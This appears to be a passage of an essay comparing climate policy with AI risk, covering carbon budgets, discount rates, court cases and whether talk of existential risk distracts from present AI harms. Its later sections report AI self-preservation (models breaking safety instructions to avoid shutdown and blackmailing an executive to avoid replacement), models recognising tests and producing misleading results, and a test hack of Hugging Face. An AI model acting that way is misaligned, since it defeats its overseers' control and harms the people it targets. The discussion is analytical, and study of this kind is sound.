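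Under the budget, each year of delay takes two years off the time available to cut emissions to zero, long before the worst harm arrives. If emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year for ten years, only 160 billion tonnes of the budget will be left, and emissions will have to fall to zero in under eight years instead of 28.

Governments use interim targets for the same purpose. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires ministers to cap emissions for successive five-year periods and to set each cap about twelve years ahead. Most voters can check these caps within their lifetimes, which few could do with a promise about 2100. British emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, but much of the fall came from closing coal power stations, and it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, has argued for moving the focus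 of climate strategy from 2100 to the next few decades. The college's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* explains that a plan that only has to meet its goal in 2100 can allow dangerous warming first and rely on later generations to remove the carbon dioxide.

A countdown is the simplest and most controversial version of a budget. The IPCC's 2018 report stated that if warming continued at its current rate, it would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. Newspapers took the earlier end of the range and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Wagner and Samaras argue in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* that the deadline is wrong as a date for disaster, because the harm increases with each bit of warming rather than suddenly in 2030. But they agree that keeping warming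 to 1.5°C required deep emissions cuts by about then.

The countdown is also inexact, because its length depends on the chosen odds of success and on how past warming is measured. At the 2018 rate of emissions, the IPCC's budget for a two-in-three chance of success would have lasted ten years. Another way of measuring past warming extended the budget for an even chance to 18 years.

Asayama and colleagues think such deadlines are dangerous, for several reasons:

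- Politicians who can't meet a deadline may extend it. They could let temperatures pass the limit and promise to bring them down later, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would hide the problem without cutting emissions.
- Talk of an emergency could help someone justify authoritarian government.
- A single number crowds out other questions, such as whether a policy is fair.
- If the date passes and life goes on, people may stop believing climate scientists.

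This is a commentary rather than an experiment, and its harshest claim, that deadlines are "self-defeating", goes further than its evidence. Its authors acknowledge that school strikes around the world, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency all followed the slogan. The slogan can't have caused all of this, because Greta Thunberg began the first school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC published, but it clearly didn't stop people from protesting.

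Their worry about what happens when a date passes has more support. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate, and that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions failed to fall after 2020. When that deadline arrived, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" The temperature limit has caused similar trouble. When 2024 became the first full year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, and many switched to arguing that every fraction of a degree matters. That argument fits the science better than the idea of a sudden threshold, and it doesn't depend on a deadline.

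### What courts have decided

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a carbon budget to assess the country's 2019 climate law. The law required emissions in 2030 to be 55% below their 1990 level but left later years largely unplanned, and complainants, many of them young, had challenged it. The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide. The judges reasoned that the law would let the country use up most of this by 2030. Because almost everything people do still causes emissions, they argued, the young complainants would then face cuts so severe that they would lose freedoms older Germans had enjoyed.

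The court ordered parliament to plan for the years after 2030. Within months, lawmakers raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. No message in any of the experiments had a comparable effect. But in 2024 parliament loosened the law, replacing binding yearly limits for individual sectors, such as transport, with a more flexible overall target.

The complainants won because the judges found that a law already in force was wrongly using up a carbon budget that living people would need later. The judges said the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but individuals can't sue on that basis alone, and a person who will be born in 2090 can't sue at all. The court rejected the claim that Germany had failed in its duty to protect the complainants from climate change itself.

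The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, addressed future generations more directly in July 2025. Law students in the Pacific islands had begun campaigning six years earlier to bring the question before the court, and Vanuatu's government took up their cause. The judges unanimously concluded that international law obliges states to protect the climate. A state that fails to do so, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them, may be acting unlawfully and may owe compensation. The judges also said that states should consider the interests of future generations, but they treated this as a guide to interpreting existing duties rather than a separate duty.

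The opinion is advisory, so no state has to obey it, and it is too recent for anyone to judge its effect on emissions. But lawyers can cite it in national courts. A country seeking compensation would have to show that another state's unlawful conduct caused its losses, and attribution studies could supply part of the proof.

### How much a future harm counts today

When governments compare the costs and benefits of a climate policy, the result can depend on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which they count future benefits and harms for less than present ones. At a rate *r*, a harm *H* that happens in *t* years counts today as

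*H* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about *r*. Stern's 2006 review for the British government used about 1.4%, while Nordhaus has used rates of around 4.5%. A harm of $1 trillion in 100 years counts as about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and about $12 billion at Nordhaus's. A government that followed Stern would therefore be willing to spend twenty times as much to prevent it as one that followed Nordhaus.

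Both economists build up their rates in the same way:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is how much less a person's welfare counts only because it comes a year later, *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Stern set *δ* at 0.1%, *η* at 1 and *g* at 1.3%. Nordhaus later used 1.5% for *δ* and 1.45 for *η*, which give a discount rate of about 4.5% when incomes grow slightly over 2% a year.

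Stern sees no moral reason to care less about people because they are born later. His 0.1% rate allows only for the chance that humanity goes extinct, which works out to about 10% over a century. Nordhaus replies that the rate should reflect how people actually save and invest. If money invested in factories or education earns 4.5% a year, investing it there could leave future generations better off than spending it on a climate project with a lower return.

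Whether future people matter equally is only part of this dispute, though advocates often present it as the whole. Combining Stern's 0.1% with Nordhaus's other figures gives a rate of about 3.1%, at which the trillion-dollar harm would count as $47 billion, still less than a fifth of Stern's figure. The rest of the difference comes from how much richer people will be in a century and how much that should matter. The case for a high rate would be much weaker if climate damage stopped incomes from growing or fell mainly on the poor.

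The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate also gives future harm more weight. Suppose a government thinks 1.4% and 4.5% are equally likely to be right. The harm counts as $250 billion today at the lower rate and $12 billion at the higher one, for an average of about $131 billion. That is more than twice the $55 billion the government would get by using the average of the two rates, because over long periods most of the average harm comes from the lower rate. The British Treasury accepts a version of this reasoning, and lowers its standard rate from 3.5% to 2.5% for effects more than 75 years away.

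Few voters will campaign for a lower discount rate, but officials can change the rate without persuading the public. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central rate of 2% in place of the government's earlier 3%, which helped raise its estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide to $190, from a previous official figure of about $50. The change was also easy to reverse, and the Trump administration largely abandoned such estimates in 2025.

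### Do other worries push climate change out?

Climate advocates also fear that more immediate threats will draw attention away from climate change. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) credits the phrase to the Princeton psychologist Elke Weber. If the hypothesis is right, climate advocates would have to compete with wars and recessions for public concern.

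The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test of whether a new worry displaces concern about climate change, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry at once. WRVO reports that political scientists at Stony Brook University studied Twitter and found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic. But people can pay less attention to a problem without worrying less about it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that the pandemic had made them less concerned about the climate.

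Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the "finite pool of worry", the idea Weber is known for. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, they found that as people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried about them as much as before. UNSW reports that the share of Australians "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, so the pandemic didn't prevent a large increase there. The severe bushfires of 2019–20 probably explain much of that increase.

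The evidence therefore favours a finite pool of attention over a finite pool of worry. Losing attention can still delay a law, since politicians and editors respond to what people are talking about. But advocates who lose it to a pandemic or a war don't have to persuade everyone again, because most people will be about as worried as before.

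## How far does the climate comparison apply to AI?

Few of the people now working on climate change will live to see the worst of it. A wind turbine engineer who turns 50 this year won't see 2100, yet hardly anybody calls her work pointless, and she seems able to care about it. By the same reasoning, a researcher who expects AI to take over in 2126 can have good reasons to work on alignment now and can stay motivated.

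The history of climate work lends some support to starting work on AI early. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written in spring 2023, Steve Newman says people began to see warming as a potentially serious problem in the 1950s, when they had few practical ways to stop it. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when he was writing. The first World Climate Conference took place in 1979, 36 years before the Paris Agreement. Newman's advice for AI is to "play the long game" by building organisations that know the subject and have earned politicians' trust. He credits many of the well-drafted details in America's 2022 climate law to groups that had spent years doing this. Such groups can start work long before anyone knows which AI policies will be needed.

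In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Isabel Dahlgren suspects that work on both problems now lacks political will more than technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He used to think that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights, but now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably deal with much of it. If he is right, there is plenty to do now. Dahlgren doesn't discuss late takeover dates, however, and measures chosen for today's systems may not suit those of 2126.

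The engineer's example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because her motivation may not depend on 2100 at all. She can read about this summer's heatwave deaths, and most people already think of climate change as happening here and now. The scientists of 1979 are a better test, because warming was then still hard to distinguish from natural variation. They kept working, but there weren't many of them, and the school strikes came almost forty years later. Their example is a good reason to think a small research field can last before anyone can see the danger, but it gives little reason to expect a mass movement that early.

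### Measuring the danger

Climate scientists know how much warming people have caused and how fast it is growing. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (IGCC), Forster and colleagues (2026) estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. They update these figures every year. In their IGCC summary, they estimate that people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 before using up the carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is about three years of emissions at the current rate.

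Even these budget estimates change. Eight years of emissions at 42 billion tonnes a year would have cut the IPCC's 2018 budget from 580 billion tonnes to about 244 billion, so the rest of the drop presumably comes from revised estimates. Scientists still hold that carbon dioxide warms the planet, even as they revise the size of the budget.

Nobody can produce a comparable figure for takeover. There is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and estimates depend heavily on who gives them. Researchers can, however, measure what AI systems are able to do. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. This is a bit like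 measuring carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists can also estimate how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody knows how much each doubling of task length adds to the chance of takeover.

Unlike the climate, an AI system can also change its behaviour when it is being tested. The panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results.

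The institutions for assessing AI risk are also younger than the IPCC, which has been publishing since 1990. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that oversight of AI could start with a body like the IPCC, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) called for one on 26 June. Five days later, a UN panel on AI that the General Assembly had set up in 2025 published its preliminary report, so AI is less far behind climate than the essay implies. Still, the panel's first full report isn't due until 2027, and its members describe the institutions for independent risk assessment as "embryonic".

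The economics of climate change suggests that none of this excuses inaction. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* applies Martin Weitzman's argument about warming to AI, which is that a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe can justify strong policies even when nobody can say exactly how small it is. Critics answer that such reasoning would justify preparing for any imaginable catastrophe. That objection is fair when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but it is weaker when the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The bigger worry is that the 5% comes from people's judgement about machines that don't yet exist, whereas the chance of extreme warming comes largely from uncertainty within a well-tested theory.

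The remedy is also less obvious. Tech Newsday's *Hinton says AI a greater threat than climate change* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AI might prove more urgent, but that with climate change "you just stop burning carbon". The nearest equivalent would be to stop building more powerful AI. That is easier in one way, because, as *Notes from the other existential risk* points out, there are billions of emitters and only a handful of leading AI companies. But people who want restraint on AI have to argue against large benefits that its developers are pursuing, including some, such as curing cancer, that nobody claimed for coal.

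### What people can put off

Each year's emissions do lasting damage, but a year without alignment research does no damage by itself. If AI can't take over until 2126, somebody could in principle do the missing work in 2050. This difference is probably the most serious flaw in the comparison for anyone who expects a late takeover.

Newman's version of the comparison partly avoids this problem. He likens emissions to growing AI capabilities, and alignment techniques to better solar panels. Failing to improve solar panels in 1975 didn't directly warm the planet either. The early work mattered because making panels cheap took decades. Their price fell 400-fold between 1975 and 2023, or about 12% a year. If the fall had started twenty years later and continued at the same rate, panels in 2023 would have cost about twelve times as much.

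It is unclear whether alignment works the same way. Solar panels got cheaper partly because factories kept making more of them, but alignment researchers can't practise on a machine nobody has designed. Robin Hanson, who would rather wait, could argue that a richer generation with real systems to study would catch up quickly. Solar panels also now compete on price, so even people who care nothing about the climate buy them, an advantage alignment may never have. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. If he is right, the law would have to require good safety techniques. He may be a little too pessimistic, since customers do pay for AI that follows instructions, but they won't pay to remove a fault they never notice.

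Delay does cause lasting harm if people lose control by slowly handing work and decisions to AI. Their dependence then builds up much as carbon dioxide does, and each year's addition makes the total harder to reverse. Someone who expects this kind of takeover in 2126 has almost the same reason to act early as a climate campaigner, unlike someone who expects a late takeover only because they think AI will remain too weak until the 2120s.

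### Is AI misbehaviour like early warming?

Advocates of alignment work can point out that AI systems already do things their developers don't want. The United Nations panel reports that systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Chatonsky describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic placed sixteen models from major developers in a simulated company and threatened to replace them. Most tried to blackmail the executive responsible, using personal information from the company's emails.

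These results are partly comparable to the warming people can already measure. They weaken the complaint that misaligned AI is pure speculation, and they give researchers something to study. But a heatwave in 2026 and a worse one in 2080 have the same cause, and scientists can calculate how the odds change as the planet warms. They can't calculate the odds of a takeover from blackmail in a simulated office. Developers might train the behaviour away, or they might only teach later systems to hide it, and the next test could give the same result either way.

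Staged experiments are also easy to dismiss, whereas a flood can't be explained away as a test. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes the response in 2026 when an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. People were shocked at first, but then the hack was explained as a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, and news coverage moved on.

### Does distant danger crowd out present harm?

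Some critics think people should talk less about AI takeover. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the fullest case for this view that year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema*. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another's worries. Making extinction a global priority would therefore, in their view, take money and attention from work on surveillance, disinformation, job losses and climate change.

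They add that rules written for a future superintelligence may fit present problems badly. Limits on releasing AI models openly, for example, might keep a dangerous system out of circulation but also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. They also expect plenty of warning, because an AI would need people until they had automated everything from mining to chip factories. They don't want the research to stop, and say that work on detecting manipulation by AI, for instance, is useful either way. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* similarly recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on urgent harms and turn to existential risk as AI approaches human intelligence.

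A late date makes this complaint stronger. If takeover is a century away, moving money from today's victims to preventing it does certain harm now for a benefit that later generations might be able to provide themselves. If takeover is five years away, following Brookings' advice to deal with it as it approaches already means working on it now.

The complaint is also a causal claim, which its supporters have seldom tested. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version, in which talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, this attracts investment, and the investment distracts people from present harms. But ChatGPT may well have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment in AI needn't make anyone care less about biased algorithms.

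Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading nothing:

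| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

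The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them could be expected to look significant by chance alone. Only the drop of 0.42 fits the complaint, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every other row, people who read about catastrophe became more worried about present harm or stayed about the same. They also still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

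*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the complaint "simply is not true", which is too strong. Hoes and Gilardi are nearly as firm in their title and introduction, but their detailed results are mixed, and there they say more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, and they answered just after reading a few headlines. The experiments therefore tested worry more than attention, and during the pandemic attention to climate change fell while worry held up. The *Noema* essay was mostly about laws, funding and researchers' time, and the experiments leave those questions open, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

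The evidence from institutions is limited and mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of headlines about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities. The British government's AI safety summit a few days later focused mostly on extreme risks. Experts don't appear to share a single main fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three kinds of AI harm that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common answer, at 26.8%, and concentration of power, disinformation and dangerous capabilities each got more than 20%.

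Climate advocates once had a similar dispute. For years many of them treated adaptation, such as flood defences, as surrender that would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness", but he had changed his mind by 2008. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that the dispute was a mistake that left adaptation underfunded for decades. In AI, either camp's work could be neglected if the other wins the argument.

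### If AI danger comes first

People with short AI timelines see AI as a nearer danger than climate change, which is usually the example of a distant one. Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" because the greatest climate risks are decades or even centuries away, while some experts fear an AI catastrophe within several years. TechSpot reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

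At the present rate of warming, the planet will be about 1.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures in 2038, Toby Ord's median date for AI able to take over. That is bad, but well short of what scientists fear most. If takeover comes in 2126 instead, the same rate would bring warming of about 4°C by then. The rate will surely change over a century, so the 4°C figure is only an illustration. But someone confident that takeover is a hundred years off should expect severe climate damage first, with people coping with it while they try to keep AI under control.

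Some climate researchers have begun to ask what early AI danger would mean for their work. The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* sets out three broad AI scenarios and discusses how its readers might change the way they communicate research, train graduate students and work with AI safety researchers. It doesn't recommend any single response. A project at the University of Waterloo invites graduate students to apply lessons from climate communication, such as choosing trusted messengers, to existential risk from AI.

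Climate researchers have reason to be cautious about changing their plans because of AI forecasts. Projects that bring benefits within a few years, such as cooling centres for heatwaves, are worth doing under almost any AI forecast, while a forty-year plan loses some of its expected value if AI may transform the world first. But if many climate researchers left for AI safety and the forecasts of early transformation turned out to be wrong, the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime would still be in the atmosphere.
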